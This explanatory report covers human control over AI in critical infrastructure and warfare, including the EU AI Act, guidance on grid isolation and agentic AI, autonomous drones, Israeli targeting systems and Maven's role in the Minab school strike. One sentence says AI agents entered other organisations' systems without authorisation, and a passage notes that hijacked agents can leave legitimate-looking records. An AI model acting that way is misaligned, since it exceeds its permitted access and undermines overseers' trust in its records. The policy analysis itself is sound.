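Governments have accepted a norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure, but the norm does not require a person to make any particular decision. The degree of human control depends on what the software does. Software that balances a power grid comes under civil safety rules, some voluntary and others not yet in force. Software that defends the grid by disconnecting parts of it may have to act faster than a person can. Software that attacks another country's grid comes under military policy, much of it secret.

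### Running a grid or a water plant

Power grids have relied on automatic decisions for decades. When a protective relay detects a fault, it opens a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, because a person would react too late to save the equipment. The relay follows a fixed rule that engineers can test. A program that has learned from data may balance the load better, but its mistakes are harder to predict and explain.

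The European Union has the strictest rules on paper. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heat or electricity. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs and stop them. The operator must assign competent staff to do this. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

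This standard amounts to a human on the loop, since nobody has to approve each command to a substation. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed those for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. The law firm VdA gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI embedded in products or serving as their safety component. The Act excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore not cover an army's own program for defending the grid, but it would still cover a utility's control software,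 even if the utility supplied an air base.

The United States and its partners rely on advice. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the American infrastructure security agency and eight other agencies in seven countries. Operational technology is the software and equipment, such as pumps and breakers, that control physical processes. The agencies advise operators to "limit" AI's active control of this technology without a human in the loop, which is weaker than advising them to prevent it. They say more firmly that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

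The agencies also want every AI system to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose that skill. Operators who have lost it would have little use for a right to override the software.

The guidance is explicitly voluntary. American grid companies must meet binding reliability and cybersecurity standards, but these are mainly about keeping the grid working and secure, whatever software it uses.

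China has both recommendations and binding law. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which an influential standards body released in September 2025, calls for human control at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) lists the misuse of critical infrastructure among the risks the framework covers. Taken literally, final human authority is a stricter standard than the EU's, but it is only a recommendation.

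China's Cybersecurity Law, binding since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure, including energy and water companies, to back up important systems, prepare emergency plans and assess their risks every year. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the fines and added a general article on AI, in which the state promises to support research and supervise risks more closely. These duties concern network security more than who approves a command.

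For the next year, a European utility can give AI control of a pumping station without meeting the EU AI Act's oversight duty, although other safety laws still apply. American and Chinese utilities have advice on what role humans should play, and they must follow binding security rules.

### Disconnecting at machine speed

An intruder who reaches a grid's control system could open breakers or damage equipment within minutes. The obvious defence is to cut the system off from other networks. In July 2026 American, Australian, British and Canadian agencies published advice on how to do this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*. They warn that state-sponsored hackers routinely enter infrastructure networks to prepare to disrupt them in a crisis.

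Their plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company has five steps:

1. block remote workers from the control systems;
2. block remote access from the company's own premises;
3. cut all links between the control systems and other company networks;
4. cut the less important links to other grid operators' control systems;
5. isolate the control systems completely.

The company should define in advance what triggers each step and keep a printed copy of the plan. Isolation cuts data links but leaves the electric lines connected, so the power is meant to stay on. But an unprepared company may find that its control room depends on an office server for basic functions such as timekeeping. The agencies also warn that isolation interrupts communication with neighbouring utilities and the operators who schedule power, so companies should plan for this with both groups.

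Shutting down infrastructure in response to a cyberattack can do more harm than the attack itself. In May 2021 criminals locked computers in the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The attack had not reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers in several states ran short of petrol. People made the decision to shut down within about an hour of finding the ransom note, but software with the same authority could make it in a second, on less information.

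False alarms are the main difficulty. CISA and its partners warn that faulty AI alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns and distract operators, who then make further mistakes. They advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Serious intrusions into control systems are rare, so even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms, as with nuclear warning systems.

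The recommended limits are stricter for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from five countries advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. People must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this choice could exempt its own actions. Under this advice, an agent could flag a suspicious login but could not disconnect a region.

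The EU's oversight duty may not cover AI cyber defences. A recital in the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A program that isolates a waterworks after a suspected intrusion might therefore not be high-risk, while one that monitors water pressure would be, even though an error in either could stop the water.

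### Attacking another country's systems

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, but it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". A drone programmed to identify and attack electrical substations would generally need this review, while a program that searched a network for the same substations and opened their breakers would not, even though it could cut power to the same hospitals. The directive also covers "non-kinetic" force, so the Department of Defense left out cyber capabilities deliberately.

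Despite this exclusion, the law of armed conflict still applies to them in war, and the United States has separate rules for cyber operations. The known parts of those rules cover who may authorise an operation. A directive that President Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the next year required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with a classified memorandum that reportedly let the defence secretary approve more operations. Under either policy, an official can approve an operation without approving each action the software then takes.

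In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Force published the principles that its operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. These principles require control over an operation's effects, which a commander might achieve by testing the software thoroughly beforehand as well as by supervising it live.

Requiring a person to approve each automated action would prohibit some attacks altogether. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the attackers could not rely on steering the program once it was inside. Stuxnet spread from computer to computer and did damage only where it found industrial equipment arranged like the plant's. It therefore had a target profile, and it worked without a link to its operators for much the same reason an army might want the example drone to.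 It did not need machine learning. Researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

Automated cyber defences can also counterattack. In 2014 Edward Snowden told the magazine *Wired* that the US National Security Agency was developing a program, MonsterMind, that would detect attacks and could strike back without human involvement. The agency did not confirm this. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so an automatic counterattack might hit a hospital whose computers the attackers had hijacked. Human approval would be most useful before retaliation because, unlike blocking an attack, it requires knowing who sent it.

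### The norm against damaging infrastructure

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for conduct in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote calling on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

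States reaffirmed the norms in July 2025, when a UN working group open to all member states adopted its final report by consensus. On the eve of the decision, the group's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, was still appealing to delegations for "utmost flexibility" (Gafoor, 2025). States also agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the Stimson Center describes as focused more on practical action than on dialogue alone. The norms remain voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, calls the agreement a significant breakthrough but says that negotiators watered down language on putting the norms into practice.

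Formal acceptance of the norm is therefore about as wide as it could be, but conduct has not matched it. In December 2015, months after the experts had finished their report, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In a second attack in 2016, malicious software opened breakers by itself. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. Russia denies responsibility, as governments accused of such attacks usually do. These denials suggest that states see some disadvantage in openly breaking the norm, but they also make the norm hard to enforce.

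The wording covers only intentional damage, which leaves a large gap because self-spreading software can go well beyond its target. The NotPetya program, which the United States and Britain attribute to the Russian military, was aimed at Ukraine in 2017 but also crippled ports and companies around the world. A government could argue that it never intended the wider damage.

The other gap is that a state can hide software in a rival's grid for use in a future war without damaging anything yet. In 2024 American and allied agencies accused Chinese hackers of doing this in American energy and water networks, which China denies. *The New York Times* had reported in 2019 that the United States was placing similar code in Russia's grid. Governments that want to keep such access have little reason to support a stricter norm.

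Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons but has proposed a UN convention on information security. The United States and most European governments have replied that existing law and the voluntary norms should come first. Western governments suspect that Russia wants the convention to justify controlling what people read online. Russia's claim in Geneva that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons therefore reflects its view of those weapons more than a general dislike of treaties.

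### A blackout that looks like an attack

Suppose country A supplies a tenth of its neighbour B's electricity over one large line, and the two are in a tense border dispute. A's defensive software wrongly flags a contractor's unusual login as an intrusion. It blocks remote access, separates the control systems from the office network and cuts the data link to B's grid operator. It then opens the breakers on the line to B, a step that goes beyond the agencies' plan. Its designers programmed this step because they feared an intruder might use the breakers to cause damage.

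B suddenly loses a tenth of its electricity supply. Its automatic protection disconnects several districts to save the rest of the grid, including one that contains a military headquarters. B's engineers can see that the breakers opened on A's side with no fault on the line, but the data link through which they might have learned why is dead. B's generals could reasonably suspect that A is preparing to attack, even though no person in either country decided to cut off anyone's power.

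A government could plausibly suspect a cyberattack after a blackout. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, officials and the press considered one within hours. The next day, the Spanish grid operator ruled out an intrusion into its systems, and investigators later attributed the blackout to a rise in voltage that spread through the grid. Spain was not in a confrontation with a neighbour, so its government could safely wait for an explanation.

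A might not be able to explain itself quickly. If its software was an AI agent, investigators would have to reconstruct a chain of automated decisions from long, fragmented records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such chains make responsibility hard to assign, and that a hijacked agent can leave records that look legitimate. A's own engineers might need days to rule out that a third country had manipulated the software. B would also have to trust records that A had selected.

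A has probably not broken the norm on infrastructure, because it did not intend to damage B. Under another of the 2015 norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context and how hard it is to establish who was responsible. That is good advice for B, but it doesn't supply the information B's leaders need. If they retaliated against A's grid, they would be damaging it intentionally.

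It is also unclear whether the civil rules would have prevented the mistake. The recital on cybersecurity might exclude A's software from the EU's oversight duty, which doesn't require approval of each action anyway. The agencies' advice on agents would have helped, since opening the line is plainly a high-impact action, but A's company was free to ignore that advice.

The best remedy is to let software take the early steps alone but require a person to approve the step that cuts off another country. Blocking a remote login is easy to reverse and harms few people. Once the software has cut the data links, an outside intruder can't send new commands, so the operator usually has time to make a phone call before disconnecting the line. But malicious software already inside the control system could act during the call. A would have to accept that risk to its equipment to lower the risk of a confrontation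 with B.

The two grid operators could also agree on emergency contacts they can reach without the data link, and tell each other what would trigger a disconnection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already recommend that companies record emergency contacts for their connections to other organisations. In a border dispute, the contacts should probably include the two governments as well as the engineers.

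Blame is even harder to assign when no government is running the software. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. If such an agent entered a foreign power company's systems, the government of that country would have to decide whether to blame the AI company or the state where it is based. Under the 2015 norms, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but a government that learned of the intrusion only afterwards could say it had not known.

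### Why the commitments are weaker

Governments can easily promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands, because few leaders want to give up that decision and they expect to make it rarely, if ever. Infrastructure software, by contrast, makes routine decisions all day, many of them too fast for a person. A general rule requiring human approval would block dangerous programs, but it would also prevent protective relays from disconnecting faulty equipment in time.

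Conventional autonomous weapons are difficult to define, but a drone with a warhead is recognisably a weapon. Cyber weapons are harder to identify, because a program that maps a power grid to defend it can also map one for an attack. A ban would have to depend on what the program's users intended, which inspectors could hardly establish from the code. Governments are also unlikely to let inspectors see the code, because many cyber weapons depend on a flaw that the victim could repair after learning of it.

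Responsibility is also divided because armies own the drones and missiles that the Geneva talks would regulate, while private companies own much of the critical infrastructure and the software that runs it. A government can promise that its own hackers will show restraint, but it needs domestic law to control a utility's automatic defences. The EU has such a law but has postponed the relevant part.

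States can make some useful commitments despite secrecy and divided ownership. For example, neighbouring states could agree that a person must approve any deliberate disconnection of a cross-border power line, except where a relay acts to protect equipment from an electrical fault. They would not have to define or reveal any cyber weapon, and each side could see from its own meters when the other had disconnected the line.

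## Does the use of AI in war match what governments say?

The use of AI in war mostly matches what governments say, largely because their policies leave out much of what armies do with it. In the best-documented cases, software recommended targets that officers then approved, or steered a drone on its final approach to a target its operator had already chosen. National definitions of autonomous weapons usually exclude both uses. The evidence that a weapon has found and killed a person by itself is much weaker.

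### Libya and the Kargu-2

The claim that an autonomous weapon has already killed people usually refers to Libya in 2020. In March of that year, forces of the Tripoli government were pursuing troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops and their convoys. It said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target.

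The panel described the drones' programming, not what any one of them did. It did not name anyone killed by a Kargu-2, give the time and place of an attack made without a link to an operator, or explain how it knew which setting the operators had used. The same passage also covers remotely piloted drones, so those may have caused the casualties.

STM, the drone's manufacturer, had advertised both autonomous and manual modes. After the report attracted attention in 2021, STM's chief executive told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. The company had a commercial reason to make both claims. An autonomous killing in Libya is possible, but the published evidence does not establish that one happened.

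Turkey's policy would permit either version, because it allows autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised in advance. A commander who set the Kargu-2 to search a particular road could claim to have met that standard.

### Ukraine and Russia: the last few hundred metres

In Ukraine, both sides rely on small drones that a pilot steers by live video. The video often fails just before impact, because the enemy jams the signal or the drone drops behind trees or buildings. The usual remedy is last-stage guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

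Under the Pentagon's directive this would be a semi-autonomous weapon, because the pilot has chosen the particular vehicle. But once the link is gone, the pilot can't call off the attack if a bus pulls in front of the vehicle, or if the software loses the vehicle and locks on to something else.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. Outsiders cannot check these figures, because neither army publishes a full record of its launches and misses. Manufacturers and drone units supply most such figures and benefit from high hit rates. The rates also don't show whether the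 software chose the target.

Some companies and officials have claimed that drones do more than guide themselves in the last stage of an attack. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone, which can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, had been used on a small scale to attack targets without human involvement. Nobody has independently confirmed this. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and published pictures of the computer inside it. The hardware supports the claim that the drone could run image-recognition software, but does not show that Russian operators let it choose targets. Gerald Mako reported in 2026 that Russian commanders still made the final decision to attack.

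Automatic recognition also has practical limits. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian drone specialist, Matviyuk, who says that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. The article compares this with Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, which showed that Maven, the main American targeting software, correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Both sets of figures concern finding a target. Following a vehicle that a pilot has already marked is much easier, which helps explain why armies automated it first.

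Ukraine's conduct therefore broadly fits its reported readiness to accept a new protocol, though Saker's claim, if true, would be an exception.

It is harder to show that Russia's actions contradict its stated position, because that position lets each state choose its own form of control. A V2U drone that searched for targets and attacked them on its own after losing its link to the operator would go against Russia's recommendation that an operator monitor such weapons continuously. But Russia could reply that the recommendation was not a rule, or that the drone falls outside its definition of an autonomous weapon because an operator launched it.

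### Gaza: twenty seconds for each name

The Israeli military has used at least two systems to help find targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation that the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

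According to these officers, Lavender used mass surveillance data to score Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, commanders approved the routine use of its lists after staff had checked a sample and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another system alerted the military when a marked man entered his home.

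An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in a little over 200 hours. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The military did not attack everyone Lavender had marked, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military may attack, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the definitions in international law and military orders.

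A talk from before the war makes the first part of this denial hard to accept. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, told a conference in Tel Aviv that his team had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown Hamas commanders. The program started from known members, looked for people with similar features and ranked them. He also said that people, not the machine, made the decisions. The talk supports the claim that the military had such tools, but it does not confirm the 20-second figure or show how Israel used Lavender after October 2023.

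Outsiders would need the military's own records to check how long officers spent on each name. The officers were anonymous and described their own units, mostly early in the war. Other analysts could also have spent hours on a name before a short final check, though the officers said that often nobody had examined the raw intelligence behind the machine's selection.

If the officers are right, the practice contradicts the military's assurance that analysts examine each target independently, but not what Israel says in Geneva. The talks there concern weapons, and Lavender and the Gospel only help to identify targets, as the Romanian outlet Prompt Media (2026) points out.

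Israel argues that human judgment counts at every stage. By that argument, the most important judgment in the use of Lavender was probably where to set the score above which a person became a possible target. Lowering that threshold could add thousands of people to the list without anyone considering them individually.

### Iran: targeting with Maven

The United States' largest known use of AI-assisted targeting came in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, machine learning had already helped identify targets for a night of strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, when American forces hit more than 85 sites. A senior technology official at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, announced this in the military's first such statement about individual strikes.

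US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, or about 460 a day, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told the Post that American and Israeli forces both used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir produces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system is a product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces.

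Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, reducing hours or days of work to minutes.

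Sources disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which works with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) writes that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

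### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. Sometime between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, and satellite pictures later showed separate entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. But people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it gave Central Command.

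Several people or offices could have caught the mistake:

- In 2019 intelligence analysts noticed the changes at the site, but they recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation.
- Before the war, military officials ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
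- Reviewers normally look over planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they see something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of specialists from ten people to one.

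### Did AI contribute to the strike?

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error looked like an ordinary human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. A closely similar error occurred in 1999, long before the military used AI in this way, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA supplied wrong targeting data based partly on old maps.

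By October, Bloomberg had reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated pictures and an over-reliance on AI. Officials said some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. NDTV reports that Palantir has since changed the software to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

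These accounts are compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, and the software may have worked as its makers intended. But if officers wrongly believed that Maven checked the age of its data, they had less reason to check it themselves. This is a form of automation bias, and a more accurate program might not fix it, because people tend to trust accurate programs more.

Speed probably mattered as well. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the administration's urgency had shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven made it easier to prepare that many. But the school was a fixed target on a list drawn up before the war, so nobody had to decide within minutes whether to strike it. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit such targets is different from responding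 under attack, especially in an operation the attacker chose to launch.

One official inquiry has reportedly tied the strike to the use of AI, though only as a contributing cause, and the public has not seen its report. Officials said in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. It does not appear to have been released by early December. The House and Senate drafts of the defence bill both contain language meant to force its disclosure, though the House draft calls for disclosure to the House armed services committee.

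On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The finding rests on the failure to verify the target, and officers have a duty to verify targets whether or not they use software. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This explanation differs from that of an old database entry, though both could be true. The Trump administration rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

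### Was a human in the loop?

Formally, the use of AI in war matches what governments say. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The Pentagon said in June that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and nothing public contradicts this.

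The Minab case mostly shows how little that statement guarantees. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so its tests and senior reviews did not apply to Maven as a source of recommendations. The Tomahawk flew to coordinates that people had approved, and neither the directive nor the phrase "human in the loop" specifies how recent the information behind that approval must be. The targeting doctrine that the military revised in April warns officers to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output", NDTV reports, but the military approved it after the strike.

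The record fits another American commitment less well. The Political Declaration on military AI asks states to train personnel to understand the limits of their AI systems and to reduce automation bias. If officers at Central Command believed Maven performed a check that it did not, their training fell short of this standard. However, the current administration may not feel committed to the declaration.

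### Why wreckage and video rarely settle the matter

Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* concluded from videos, satellite pictures and interviews that guided weapons had directly hit the school in Minab and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. Journalists identified a Tomahawk in a video of the attack on the base. But this evidence could not show whether Maven had proposed the school as a target, how long an officer had looked at it or what was on the screen, so Amnesty asked that the official investigation examine how the military had used AI at each step.

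Decision-support software leaves no trace at the scene of a strike, because a missile flies to its coordinates the same way whether an analyst or a program suggested them. Investigators would need headquarters records, such as the recommendation, the data behind it, and when each person opened and approved it. Armed forces usually classify these records.

A drone that carries its own recognition software leaves more evidence, but that evidence is still ambiguous. A processor and a camera in the wreckage show what the drone might have been able to do. The setting that determined whether it needed approval may have been in memory that the explosion destroyed, or in the operator's control unit miles away. The same problem applies to the Israeli Harop drones that India used against Pakistan in May 2025. A Harop can home in on a radar by itself, or an operator can guide it by camera, so its fragments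 do not show which way India used it.

Video from the drone is limited evidence of what the software did. Many clips show a box around a vehicle, but the box looks the same whether the pilot or the software drew it. If the link fails, the recording stops, so it doesn't show what the drone does without the pilot's control. Armies also choose which clips to publish, and they are much more likely to show successful attacks than a drone diving at the wrong vehicle.

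The people who do know often have a reason to mislead. A manufacturer may exaggerate its drone's autonomy to increase sales, then play it down after bad publicity. An army may deny autonomy to avoid legal trouble, while its enemy alleges it for propaganda. Insiders such as the Israeli officers are often the best source, but they usually know only their own unit's practice.

Even a government that tells the truth about how it uses AI in war would have difficulty proving it. If a person did carefully approve every target in Iran, the Pentagon could not prove this to outsiders without opening its records. The Senate committee's draft would require targeting records that an American investigator might be able to examine, but Iran and the families in Minab would have no right to see them.

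## Would delegating decisions to AI make crises harder to control?

Delegating decisions to AI would probably make a crisis harder to control if software can use force, or push a leader towards using it, before anyone has checked what the other side intended. It could make a crisis easier to control if it only replaces pilots and sailors with machines, because governments find losing a machine easier to accept than losing a person. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from games and surveys, since there is no well-documented crisis in which both sides relied on autonomous weapons.

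### How a crisis could get out of hand

Leaders in a crisis use time to check reports, argue with advisers and give the opponent a chance to back down. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards air strikes in response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but after almost a week of discussion he announced a naval blockade. A force that lets software return fire within seconds gives up that time for the decisions it delegates, and its opponent may then feel pressed to act sooner too. Software could also give leaders more time to think, for example by sorting intelligence in five minutes instead of an hour. The outcome depends on whether commanders use the time saved to think or to act earlier.

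Automated systems can also escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. Suppose country A sets its uncrewed patrol boats to fire a warning shot at any vessel that comes within two kilometres, and country B sets its boats to fire back at any gun that fires near them. A current carries one of B's boats within two kilometres of one of A's. A's boat fires a warning shot, B's boats fire back and sink it, and A's shore battery, which has standing orders to protect the patrol, fires on B's boats. This could take less than a minute. Commanders approved their own side's rules but not the resulting sequence, which nobody could have tested because each side keeps its software secret. The same problem can arise without weapons, as when A's defensive software cut off a power line in a border dispute.

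Some writers call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. The fall in one important futures market stopped after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, but two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that can order a pause.

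Replacing people with machines can also make it harder to send and read signals in a crisis. A government can show that it would fight for a place by stationing its own troops there, as the United States did in West Berlin, because an attack that killed them would be hard to ignore. A drone stationed there would be a weaker signal because its loss would be easier to ignore. Software may also miss signals that a person would understand. A captain who sees an enemy ship slow down and turn its guns away may take this as an offer to step back, while a program that measures only distance and speed would still register an armed ship within range.

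AI could also make a government fear that an enemy can destroy its nuclear weapons in a single attack. RAND (2018), an American research institute, warned that today's nuclear balance relies on several conditions that may not hold, including that some weapons are too hard to find. Mobile missile launchers survive by moving and hiding, but software that combined satellite pictures, drone video and social media posts might track them. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) quotes Edward Geist, a co-author of the RAND paper, as saying that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability".

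The fear of a disarming strike could be greater than the danger of one, as an invented example shows. Country B has 50 mobile launchers, and country A's software gives it a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance that A destroys all 50 is about 0.5 per cent, and on average five survive to retaliate, so no sane leader would attack. At 99 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying all of them rises to about 61 per cent. B doesn't know which figure is right, and A may not know either. In a crisis, B might disperse its launchers, give local commanders permission to fire, or use the weapons before it lost them. Any of these would worry A, even if A's software was much worse than B believed.

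Bad advice from AI could have a similar effect. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts at a RAND workshop worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had been fed wrong information. James Johnson goes further in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), arguing that decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. That seems too sweeping, since a tool that pointed out that a satellite picture was old would support critical thinking. His argument applies better to leaders who stop asking where a recommendation came from.

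### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

On 20 June 2019, with relations between the two countries already very bad, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large, expensive surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off. He said officers had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not lead to a wider war because nobody was aboard the aircraft.

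Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this idea with what he calls comparative wargames. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals had to respond after an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. The games were nearly identical, except that some groups learned the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. The groups that had lost a drone escalated less, he wrote in the online magazine War on the Rocks. He then checked the result on other people with a survey experiment.

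This is better evidence than most wargames provide, because only one fact differed between the groups. With a single game, a researcher can't tell whether the players' choices came from the technology, the scenario or one forceful player. However, the players were responding to an imaginary loss and didn't have to answer to voters or bereaved families.

An earlier abstract by Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force more often, even though they help limit escalation once a crisis has begun. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about his book, attributes both effects to leaders being more willing to send a machine into a dispute and less likely to retaliate when they lose it. Drones therefore create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", the range of steps between peace and all-out war.

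Lin-Greenberg's players lost a remotely piloted drone. The example drone, which picks its own targets within a search area, could instead kill 30 people on a bus or sink a crewed patrol ship. The other side would then have suffered deaths, and the attacker's lack of a crew would be little comfort. His findings support replacing crews with machines, especially for surveillance, but they provide very little evidence about letting those machines decide when to fire.

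Better information can calm a crisis too. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, damaging some buildings but killing nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it from launch, which helped the country's leaders treat it as a strange, isolated event rather than the start of an attack, and they did not retaliate. AI that tracked such a missile more accurately, or detected that no other launchers were being readied to fire, could help leaders wait. The benefit depends on the information being right and on both sides having it. Information that reassures one country by showing all of its rival's launchers would frighten the rival.

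### Rare errors and many encounters

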